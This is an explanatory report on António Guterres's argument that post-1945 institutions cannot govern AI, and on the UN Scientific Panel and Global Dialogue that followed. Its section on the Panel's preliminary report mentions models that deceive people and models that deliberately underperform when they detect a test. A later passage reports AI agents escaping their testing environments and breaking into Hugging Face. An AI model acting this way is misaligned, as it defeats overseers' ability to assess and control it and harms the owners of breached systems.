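# António Guterres's argument that institutions built for 1945 cannot govern AI, and the UN bodies that followed

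## What did Guterres argue about the institutions of 1945 and AI?

António Guterres, who became Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) in January 2017, argues that the world's main international institutions cannot govern artificial intelligence (AI), or much else their founders never faced, because they took shape at the end of the Second World War. He made this case most fully in September 2024, around the Summit of the Future, a meeting of UN member states in New York, and has repeated it since in different words. His second and last term ends on 31 December 2026.

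### The institutions and the summit

All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on matters such as AI are not binding. The Security Council, which has 15 members, is much stronger. It can impose sanctions and authorise military action, as Mishra (2025) explains in *Guterres calls for urgent reform of the Security Council*. Five members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) hold permanent seats, and any one of them can veto a resolution. The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and speaks for the organisation but cannot give orders to states. Guterres said in an August 2026 interview with the Financial Times, also published by The Irish Times as *Superpowers need to understand things have changed* (2026), that the Secretary-General "has a voice and some convening capacity".

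The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for development, belong to the same generation. Both go back to the Bretton Woods agreement, which governments signed in 1944 to shore up the world economy after the war (Massoud, 2023, *UN chief says 'time to reform' Bretton Woods and the Security Council*). When Guterres talks about "the international financial architecture", he mainly means these two institutions.

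According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024* (2024), Guterres first proposed the Summit of the Future in a 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, and the General Assembly took up the preparations in September 2022. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the opening of the Summit of the Future's Action Days*, Guterres said he started the process because of conflict, climate change, "unregulated technologies", stalled development goals, and multilateral institutions too weak to respond to any of these problems.

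Four days before the summit, the South African journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease asked Guterres why this declaration would be the start of anything, when leaders had signed many like it and most were being ignored. Guterres answered that the earlier texts were about "what" the world needed and this one was about "how", because nobody could carry out the old promises without reformed institutions (United Nations, 2024). He named the Security Council, the Bretton Woods institutions, AI and climate as areas with a serious governance problem. AI was therefore one case among several in an argument that predated his interest in applying it to AI.

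### What he said, and what he did not

The phrase "institutions built for 1945" summarises Guterres's argument and does not seem to be his own wording. It does not appear in his op-ed, press conference or summit speech of September 2024, or in his main speeches of January and July 2026. The closest wording is in a speech of 12 September 2024, published by the United Nations as *Remarks to the Global Call on the Summit of the Future* (2024), in which he said that institutions could not keep up because "they are designed for another era and another world".

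Before that, Guterres had used the year 1945 to make a narrower point about who held power. At a press conference in Hiroshima in May 2023, he said that the Security Council and the Bretton Woods institutions reflected the power relations of 1945, according to Deccan Herald's *UN chief says it's time to reform Security Council and Bretton Woods*. That September he told the General Assembly much the same, adding that many countries were still under colonial rule at the time, as Daily Tribune's *Global governance is stuck in time* (2023) shows. Singh (2023) reported that the address also mentioned disruptive technologies, but in a list of existential threats alongside the climate crisis. In these 2023 remarks, he did not tie 1945 to technology.

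Guterres's arguments about the institutions of 1945 and about AI came closer together in September 2024. In an op-ed that the United Nations circulated before the summit, he called many global institutions "a product of the 1940s", a time before globalisation, decolonisation and space travel, "never mind cyberspace". At a press conference on 18 September he said that they "were born in a bygone era for a bygone world". On 22 September, in *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) at the Summit of the Future*, he told leaders that multilateral institutions could not respond effectively to political, economic, environmental or technological challenges.

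Guterres made the argument most bluntly sixteen months later, in his last annual speech on priorities, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's General Assembly Remarks on Priorities for 2026* (2026): "1945 problem-solving will not solve 2026 problems". The surrounding sentences make clear that this remark was not about AI, though it is easy to read it that way.

### The argument in steps

Guterres never sets the argument out formally. Pieced together from these texts, it goes roughly like this:

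1. States designed the main global institutions in the 1940s, for the countries, the economy and the dangers of that decade.
2. Since then well over a hundred states have joined the UN and economic weight has moved towards developing countries, while power inside the institutions has moved far less.
3. Institutions that give today's countries and people too little say lose legitimacy, and eventually the authority to get anything done.
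4. The founders did not foresee technologies such as AI, which now change faster than the institutions do and which companies develop with hardly any international rules.
5. AI affects every country, and no country can govern it alone.
6. States should therefore reform the old institutions and build arrangements for AI in which all of them take part, while keeping to the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty.

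Steps 2 and 3 are the representation claim, that post-war institutions give today's countries and people too little say. Step 4 is the technology claim, that institutions from the 1940s cannot keep up with technologies nobody foresaw then. Each could be true without the other. Africa would have no permanent seat on the Security Council even if AI did not exist, and a Council with permanent African members might still be far too slow to govern AI.

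The op-ed joins them with the sentence "The governance of AI cannot be left to the rich". On this view, good rules written quickly by a few wealthy countries would not be enough, because other countries would have to live under rules they had no part in making. That is a claim about fairness, and it needs step 5 to be a claim about effectiveness too. Guterres stated step 5 most plainly in June 2026, in remarks on the Charter's anniversary that the United Nations published. He said that no country alone could govern AI, end a pandemic or shield its people from global shocks.

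Guterres's proposals have become more specific over time. In 2024 he mostly offered the UN as a platform where governments, companies and researchers could meet. In his final address to the General Assembly, in September 2026, he called on the countries that lead in AI to share information on safety risks and cooperate on testing (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars in his last assembly address*, 2026). In November he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and work towards a joint framework for managing risk, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

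### The evidence for each claim

Guterres supports his claim about representation by comparing the UN's founding with the present. When the UN began, it had 51 member states and the world economy was less than one-twelfth of its 2024 size. By the time of the summit, it had 193 members. The victors of the Second World War still dominate the Security Council, and Africa has no permanent seat. In the August 2026 interview he added that three of the five states with a veto are European, which he called unsustainable. He also argues that the financial system dates from a time when many of today's developing countries were colonies, and that it leaves them in debt without a safety net.

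These facts support his conclusion fairly well, although the Security Council has changed somewhat since 1945. The General Assembly voted in 1963 to raise the number of elected seats from six to ten, but the permanent seats and the veto remained. Guterres himself described the language on enlargement in the summit's draft text as the most concrete step since 1963.

Guterres also complained in the op-ed that global institutions leave little room for civil society and the private sector, and that young people are almost invisible in them. He offered less evidence for these complaints than for those about states, and a fair share of influence is harder to define for a company or a generation than for a state.

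Guterres's claim about technology is that AI was unforeseen, is fast, and is ungoverned. To support the first part, he listed at his press conference the changes that the "peacebuilders of the 1940s" could not have predicted: the independence and rise of developing countries, climate change, space exploration, and the internet, smartphones and social media, "all boosted by artificial intelligence". But the founders' failure to foresee these changes does not by itself show that their institutions cannot handle them.

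Guterres gave little evidence for his claim that technology was outpacing institutions. In September 2024 he said that new technologies were undergoing "runaway development" and that institutions "simply can't keep up". He was still making this argument in November 2026, when he told the Security Council that AI was reshaping economies, societies and security faster than institutions could adapt. In these statements he gave no measure of how long institutions take to act, or how long would be acceptable.

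Guterres told the summit that companies were developing AI in "a moral and legal vacuum, without governance or guardrails". In the op-ed and the speech of 12 September, he called the vacuum "ethical and legal". He did not name a missing law or a case that existing law had failed to cover. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024) reports that, two days after the summit opened, he described AI, like climate change, as an existential threat and warned that a few companies held great power over its development without adequate oversight. This part of his argument is stronger because it identifies who is making the decisions in the meantime.

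In the summit speech, Guterres first mentions AI and the vacuum, then says that institutions cannot cope, and only afterwards gives the figures on membership and the world economy. From those figures he concludes ("As a result") that the tools for peace and security and the financial architecture "reflect a bygone era". He does not draw a conclusion about AI from them, and it would be hard to. More member states and a bigger economy are reasons to share out seats differently, but they don't show whether a body can understand a new technology in time.

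The January 2026 speech follows the same pattern even more clearly. Right after the line about 1945 problem-solving, Guterres asks his audience to "consider the facts": developed economies hold a shrinking share of world output, emerging economies are growing, and trade among countries of the global South exceeds trade among those of the North by a growing margin. He concludes that financial and trade institutions need reform and that "the same goes for the Security Council".

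Guterres turns to AI some paragraphs after the 1945 line, in a passage on wealth that falls under respect for the Charter. He says that the richest one per cent hold 43 per cent of global financial assets, and that AI is too consequential for a few companies to control. *UN chief warns of a world in chaos as impunity and unpredictability spreads*, Mishra's article for the UN's own news service, also reports the AI remarks separately from the 1945 line, which it ties to financial bodies and the Security Council.

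### What he concedes

In the op-ed, Guterres wrote that the institutions of the 1940s "helped prevent World War III" and brought many countries from colonial rule to independence. In October 2025, in remarks the United Nations published, he credited the Security Council with eighty years without a war between great powers, and with helping Cambodia out of genocide and South Africa out of apartheid. He also called the Council's legitimacy "fragile" in those remarks.

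Guterres is also a little nostalgic about the cold war. Asked in September 2024 about the danger of a third world war, he said that there had been norms then, and that the two superpowers would step in together when things got out of control. He thought this had since disappeared. In his farewell address two years later, he held up the cold war rivals as a model for today's rivals in AI (ABC News, *UN chief says power has polarized the world and urges leaders to cooperate*, 2026). This is slightly at odds with the rest of his argument, because if the old institutions worked better when the great powers showed more restraint, their age is only part of the problem.

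Guterres wants to reform the structures of the 1945 institutions while keeping their principles. "Updating our structures can never mean abandoning our principles", he told reporters in September 2026 (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). In 2024 he said the founders understood that the values were timeless and that the institutions could not be "frozen in time". In January 2026 he asked states to follow the Charter "fully and faithfully" and compared it to a fixed-price menu from which nobody may pick and choose. The principles he lists are the equality of sovereign states, the ban on the threat or use of force, the peaceful settlement of disputes and respect for human rights. He wants to change who sits on the Security Council and how much say developing countries have in finance.

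Guterres draws on history to argue for repairing the institutions of 1945 rather than replacing them. Europe before 1914 had many powers but no strong common institutions, he argues, and the result was the First World War. Now that power is again spreading to more countries, he thinks weak institutions would be more dangerous than when one or two superpowers dominated.

The Charter is harder to separate from the UN's structures than Guterres suggests, because it sets up some of those structures itself. It names the five permanent members and gives them their veto, and an amendment takes effect only once all five have ratified it. Obeying the Charter therefore means accepting that any of the five can block reform of the Council. Guterres's answer is partly an appeal to self-interest. In January 2026 he warned that those who cling to privileges may suffer for it later. By August he sounded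 less patient, telling the Financial Times that "Power is never given, it needs to be taken" and that the question was how to create the conditions for taking it.

### From 1945 to machines that decide

In July 2026 Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, one of the two bodies that grew out of the summit, and restated his argument in new terms. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that institutions "were built to govern machines that follow commands" and were not ready for "machines that decide". His evidence was that AI systems now write code, act online and make choices with less and less human oversight. He also finally put numbers on AI's speed, saying that the internet took fifteen years to reach a billion people and AI took two. These figures measure how fast people adopted the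 technology, but he had no matching figure for the institutions.

This claim differs from the one about 1945 because it concerns what kind of thing the institutions can govern, rather than when or for whom states built them. A regulator set up in 2015 with perfectly fair representation would face the same difficulty if its rules assumed that a person stands behind every action of a machine. "Our institutions" must also mean something wider than before, presumably national regulators, courts and product-safety rules, since nobody built the Security Council or the IMF to govern machines. The new claim is narrower and easier to test, because one could check whether a given body of law still works when software acts by itself.

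Guterres still argued in his Geneva speech that countries lack representation, but this argument had changed too. He said that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent, and that most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures. He no longer measured exclusion by seats on the Security Council, and a permanent African seat there would not by itself give these nations a say in those decisions.

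## What did governments agree to create?

Governments agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These bodies can study and discuss AI but cannot regulate it. Fifteen months before the summit, Guterres had been open to something much stronger.

### The agency Guterres had in mind

At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, a reporter asked Guterres whether the UN should convene a discussion of AI at once. He said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the transcript in the UN's *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Guterres liked that it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions,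 "even if limited". When pressed, he said only member states could create such an agency.

Later in the briefing, Guterres said that norms for fast-moving areas "will probably be outdated tomorrow", so he preferred codes of conduct and other soft law in those areas. He wanted international law for a few red lines, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human control. His idea was therefore less firm than the comparison with nuclear inspectors suggests.

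Five weeks later, Guterres loosened the proposal further. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and suggested three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research but has no regulatory power. He still wanted the entity to run agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance", but he told the Council that AI would be harder to control than nuclear material because powerful models were already widely available, people could move them around the world with little trace, and private companies led the field.

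### What the Advisory Body proposed instead

On 26 October 2023, the UN convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, made up of 39 experts from 33 countries. Guterres asked them to consider what a new international agency might do and when. They released their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024), on 19 September 2024, three days before the summit (UN, 2024). In it, they declined to recommend an agency for the time being.

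They gave two reasons. Nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The second is a political judgement that would apply even if the case for an agency were good.

The experts also thought the nuclear comparison failed. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of what it takes to produce them. AI is a vague term for a technology with very wide uses, and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. The IAEA's founding bargain offered peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to build nuclear weapons. Those weapons are expensive to make and hard to hide, while the experts expected AI weapons to be neither.

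The experts still named developments that might justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the release of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024. An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states kept their obligations. But the experts admitted that AI moves so fast that it may be too late to respond once a threat appears. They proposed monitoring the risks through scientific assessments and regular talks among governments, which assumes that a warning would be enough to make states act in time.

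The report's best-known evidence for a UN role is a count of the countries taking part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. The first figure partly reflects the choice of initiatives, because one was a statement by ministers of the G7, which has only seven member countries, so no more than seven could have belonged to them all. The second figure is more informative, and it supports the claim about representation with evidence about AI itself, whereas Guterres's figures are about the Security Council.

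Instead of an agency, the experts recommended seven smaller measures, including a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* shows that both were already in the first draft of the Global Digital Compact, released on 1 April 2024. The experts' interim report of December 2023 may have influenced that draft, but their final report arrived too late to shape the negotiations much.

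### The Pact, the Compact and the vote

The Pact for the Future, with the Compact annexed to it, is General Assembly resolution 79/1, which does not bind states. But the Assembly can set up bodies within the UN and instruct the UN's staff, which is why a non-binding text could create the Panel and the Dialogue.

The Compact's core provisions on AI are short. In the text that the ITU (the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency) reproduces, paragraph 55 sets four aims:

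- to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it;
- to help different countries' approaches to governing AI work together;
- to build the capacity of developing countries to use and govern AI;
- to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight".

In paragraph 56, governments agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue, and in paragraph 57 they left the terms of both to a later negotiation. The Advisory Body's other proposals appear only as requests and encouragements, if they appear at all.

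| Advisory Body's proposal | What governments adopted |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel with a yearly report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | The Panel, with one yearly report and thematic briefs when it sees a need |
| Policy dialogue twice a year, including voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents | The Dialogue, once a year for up to two days, with no provision for sharing incidents |
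| Exchange for AI standards | A call on standards organisations to work together |
| Network of training centres with shared computing power | Encouragement of partnerships, and use of existing UN mechanisms |
| Global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General propose voluntary financing options |
| Global framework for AI training data | In the AI paragraphs, a promise to cooperate on representative data sets |
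| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on an office to coordinate digital matters generally |

Governments also reduced the number of planned reviews. Under the April draft, they would have reviewed the Compact every two years, starting in the Assembly session that opened in September 2025. The final text provides for one review, in the session that opens in September 2027.

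Even this agreement was in doubt on the day. Guterres had prepared three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. When the meeting opened on 22 September 2024, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, proposed an amendment on behalf of Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) lists Iran, Syria, Venezuela and North Korea as further sponsors. The sponsors wanted the Pact to affirm the Charter's principle that the UN does not intervene in states' internal affairs, and to stress that governments make the UN's decisions. In the view of the UN (2024) news service, this would have played down civil society and business.

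Vershinin objected mainly to the procedure. The Assembly had asked for a text agreed in advance by consensus, and he said that delegations had never sat down to negotiate it paragraph by paragraph. Mexico answered that nobody had raised the Russian wording in many rounds of talks, which Venezuela disputed. Vershinin also warned that without the amendment Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus, especially on disarmament, non-governmental organisations and the UN human rights office. He did not list the AI paragraphs among his objections.

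The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, then moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed with 143 votes in favour, 7 against and 15 abstentions, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria voted against. China abstained and the United States voted in favour. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Some reports, including JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts Pact for the Future* (2024), mistakenly gave 143 to 7 as the vote on the Pact itself. The figures show how few states would publicly back Russia's challenge, but they are a poor measure of enthusiasm for the Pact, especially for its paragraphs on AI.

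### How the terms grew weaker in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the terms of the two bodies. The calendar in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows consultations from January 2025, a first draft in March and four revisions by mid-July. On 26 August, the Assembly adopted the result, Resolution 79/325, without a vote.

Governments argued most visibly over what the process should lead to. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, from a civil society project on digital policy, tracks the changes between drafts. The third revision, in June, envisaged a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The fourth replaced it with a negotiated declaration of "common understandings on priority areas". The final text drops the declaration too, and the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold consultations "to agree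 on common understandings". None of the three would have been legally binding, but a resolution or declaration is a formal, negotiated document that others can later quote back at governments, while an understanding reached in consultations need not produce one.

Meanwhile, the exclusion of military AI became stricter. The opening of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* had already limited its commitments to "the non-military domain". The second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), from early June, only recalled that limit. Three weeks later, in the third revision, negotiators added that the resolution itself did not cover military development or use. By July, in the fourth revision, they had extended the exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that wording.

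Talks on autonomous weapons can continue elsewhere, under an existing treaty on conventional arms. But an office and an army can use the same general-purpose model. The Advisory Body had made this point by contrasting general-purpose AI with aviation, where civilian aircraft are easy to tell from military ones. The Panel can assess whether a model helps people find weaknesses in software, for example, but it would have to leave out what an army might do with that model.

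### The Panel

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the text of Resolution 79/325, the Panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 candidates, whom the General Assembly appoints. He must weigh expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

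No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible. The United States and China, which dominate the development of AI, can therefore each hold at most two seats, or five per cent of the total. This limit supports the claim to representation but somewhat reduces access to the people who build the most advanced systems. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so.

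The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The members' main task is a yearly summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may write that a risk is growing and describe how well different safeguards work, but they may not tell governments which to adopt. They work from existing research, and the resolution gives them no right to information that companies keep private. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs also update the General Assembly and hear governments' views.

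### The Dialogue and the money

The Dialogue is open to all governments and to "relevant stakeholders", which in practice means companies, researchers and civil society groups. It meets once a year for up to two days alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, and the second is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source models and help for developing countries.

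The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not negotiate this summary, and *UN AI Governance*, by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, points out that this reduces its political weight. But no government can hold up the summary by refusing to agree to a sentence, and the co-chairs can report frankly on disagreements that a negotiated text would probably have hidden in vague wording.

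Governments gave the two bodies no budget of their own. Just before the Assembly adopted the Pact in 2024, a UN official told it that nobody could estimate what the bodies would cost until states settled their terms. When states settled those terms, they asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates". According to Global Partners Digital, the Dialogue has a joint secretariat made up of the ITU, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency), the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's own office.

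Anything beyond that depends on voluntary contributions from states, foundations, financial institutions and companies. AI developers could therefore help pay for the Panel that assesses their products. The resolution requires contributions to be public but does not limit their size.

### From a finding to a rule

If the Panel found that the usual safety tests miss a dangerous ability in new AI systems, it could publish that finding in its yearly report, but it could not recommend that states require better tests. The first report, a preliminary one, came out on 1 July 2026, when Guterres appeared at a press conference with the Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa (UN, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

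The Panel would then present the report at the Dialogue, where ministers, companies and others could respond to the finding or ignore it. The Dialogue's co-chairs would decide whether to include the finding in their summary. In 2027 the co-chairs of the New York meeting would take the summaries into consultations between governments. If governments agreed that testing was a priority, the finding would become a common understanding. Resolution 79/325 contains no provision for what happens if they fail to agree.

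Common understandings feed into the high-level review of the Compact, which states have scheduled for the General Assembly's 82nd session, from September 2027 to September 2028. Global Partners Digital expects the review in 2027, but the Compact gives no date within the session. This process began with the complaint that institutions are too slow for AI, yet a finding published in July 2026 would take at least fourteen months, and possibly more than two years, to reach the review.

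The review is the first scheduled point at which states could decide to negotiate binding rules. Neither the Compact nor the resolution requires them to, and they could do so sooner, since the General Assembly can open treaty talks whenever enough members want them. A treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. States may also use the review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

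## What have the Panel and the Dialogue done so far?

By early December 2026 the Panel had published a preliminary report and at least two shorter briefs, and the Dialogue had met once, for two days in Geneva. So far they have produced evidence and discussion, and in November governments argued over a resolution about the two bodies.

### Forty members

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, the most the terms allow. Eight members, a fifth of the Panel, come from Africa, which has no permanent seat on the Security Council. The Council's five permanent members have no veto on the Panel, and seven of their nationals sit on it.

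The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel first met in person in Madrid in April and published its report on 1 July.

After the September 2024 summit, governments and UN staff took nearly seventeen months to settle the Panel's terms and choose its members. The members then wrote a report in less than five months. Guterres never put a figure on how slow institutions are. The seventeen months is one such figure, though it comes from a new body rather than one that dates from 1945.

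### What the preliminary report contains

The seven areas in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* are:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- its uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

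The members warn chiefly that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. Their evidence on capabilities is strong. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in sixteen months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The members also cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

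Their case that governance is falling behind is thinner. One section has a heading about the ability "to measure or govern" AI, but all six problems under it are about measuring:

- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and largely choose which results government experts see.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training.
- Models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so these no longer separate a very capable model from a better one.
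- Some models deceive people about what they know or plan to do.
- Some may recognise that they are in a test, and could then hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose.
- Testers lack good methods for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, especially where several agents interact.

These problems still support Guterres's argument, because a regulator that cannot measure a system will struggle to regulate it, whenever the regulator was founded. But in making this case the members give no figure for how long laws or institutions take to respond, and his speeches lacked the same half of the comparison.

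The Panel found dozens of governance instruments already in use, rather than the "moral and legal vacuum" that Guterres described in 2024. *AI explained*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), puts the number above 40. The Panel's members complain that these instruments are fragmented and that hardly anyone checks whether they work. That problem calls for somebody to compare the existing rules and find out which ones do any good, rather than for new rules.

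### Who builds AI, and who can check it

The members' figures show that AI is concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies made 91 per cent of the notable models. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The computing figures leave out clusters that their owners have kept secret, but it would take a great many of those to change the overall pattern.

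Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the executive summary. The members also repeat the Advisory Body's 2024 count of 118 countries absent from the main discussions of AI governance. For AI, these findings support the representation claim better than anything about seats on the Security Council. They also show how little a seat might be worth, since a government could join the discussions by sending a delegate to Geneva and still have nobody at home who can test a model.

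One way for such countries to gain some control is to use models with downloadable weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). A hospital or ministry can run such a model on its own machines and adapt it to a local language, and the developer cannot cut off access. However, anyone else can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see who is misusing it. The members rate a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for these models and as the maximum possible, "but currently insufficient", for closed ones. The two halves of Guterres's argument therefore conflict here, because downloadable weights give more countries a say but also make the technology harder to control. The Panel describes this trade-off but does not say how to resolve it.

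The benefits described in the report depend mostly on the conditions in which the software is used. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a care network already existed to treat the people it identified.

### Uncertainty, and evidence that comes too late

The report represents a "broad consensus" of the 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Unlike IPCC reports, which use a scale of likelihoods, the executive summary does not grade its findings by confidence. The members hedge in ordinary words, so readers can tell that a claim is uncertain but often not how uncertain it is. For example, AI agents "may" bring large scientific benefits, and the doubling of task length rests on "one study".

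When studies conflict, the Panel's members report both results. For example, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members take this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers one age group in selected jobs, and some of the gap could come from which workers the researchers counted.

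The Panel's members are not allowed to prescribe policy, but they sometimes go slightly beyond that limit. They write that "proactive investment is needed" in languages and cultures that AI serves badly, and that a global fund for AI, which Guterres himself had proposed, "may help". They also assume that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this kind, which its critics dispute.

The best-known idea in the report is the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make decisions with large consequences, but collecting it takes researchers time, and AI changes in the meantime. Governments that wait may get the evidence too late to act, while those that act early may regulate the wrong thing. How much proof to require is a political judgement, and the Panel's terms do not allow it to make that judgement for governments.

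The members can suggest ways to shorten the wait. They describe testing models on tasks in realistic settings, looking inside models for hidden behaviour, and monitoring models after release, with reports of serious incidents. Most of this depends on access that companies control. Outside researchers cannot examine the inner workings of a closed model unless its developer lets them, and the Panel has no power to make developers agree.

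The dilemma applies to the Panel as well, because it works from existing research. Its next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and shorter thematic briefs are meant to fill the gap. The first test of these briefs came in July 2026, the same month as the report, when AI agents built by OpenAI got out of their testing environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Panel described the incident in a brief on AI agents as the General Assembly opened in September, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The brief came about two months after the incident, much faster than a yearly cycle, but it could still only explain what had already happened.

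### Two days in Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The UN listed Luc Frieden, the prime minister of Luxembourg, and Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, among those attending, along with people from companies, universities and civil society. It also expected more than 30 of the Panel's members. Guterres told the meeting that 193 nations were stepping through an open door together. That number is the UN's full membership, and presumably not the number of delegations present.

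Guterres set out four priorities: safety, human rights, help for developing countries, and transparency. On safety, he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to test them. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system accessible to children for risks to them, with independent oversight. Companies would also prevent their systems from making sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to a person who could help.

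On human rights, he said that machines could inform decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, but that people must make those decisions and answer for them. On transparency, he pointed to an initiative he had launched two weeks earlier, under which AI companies would publish their water use, land use and carbon emissions, and run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

Guterres's proposals for developing countries had advanced furthest. More than 20 states had nominated training centres for a UN-supported network, and he promised recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure had been nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public money for AI in developing countries was "a rounding error" in comparison.

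Guterres also raised military AI, which governments had excluded from the Dialogue. He said "AI does not respect that line" between civilian and military use, because armies use the same models and chips. He again called for international law to ban weapons that select and kill people without human control, but the Dialogue could not act on that request.

Guterres asked the Dialogue to "give the world direction", but under the terms that states had agreed the year before, the meeting could end only in a summary by its co-chairs. Governments left Geneva without a declaration, a shared safety standard or a duty to report incidents. They did get a discussion open to every member state, with a common body of evidence to draw on. This was new for countries that had belonged to none of the earlier initiatives, though it is hard to say yet how much they gained from it.

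### AI reaches the main chambers

Outside the two new bodies, 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI during the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five four years earlier. The Assembly's President, Khalilur Rahman, pointed out in his closing remarks that more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026). Guterres recalled in Geneva that only two other leaders mentioned AI in 2017, when he first did. The count shows how much attention governments now pay to AI, but not that they agree about it or that the Panel and the Dialogue caused the change, since much had happened outside the UN to worry them.

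On 23 September the Security Council held a briefing on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The Council had discussed AI before, but according to the Center on International Cooperation, this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the briefing.

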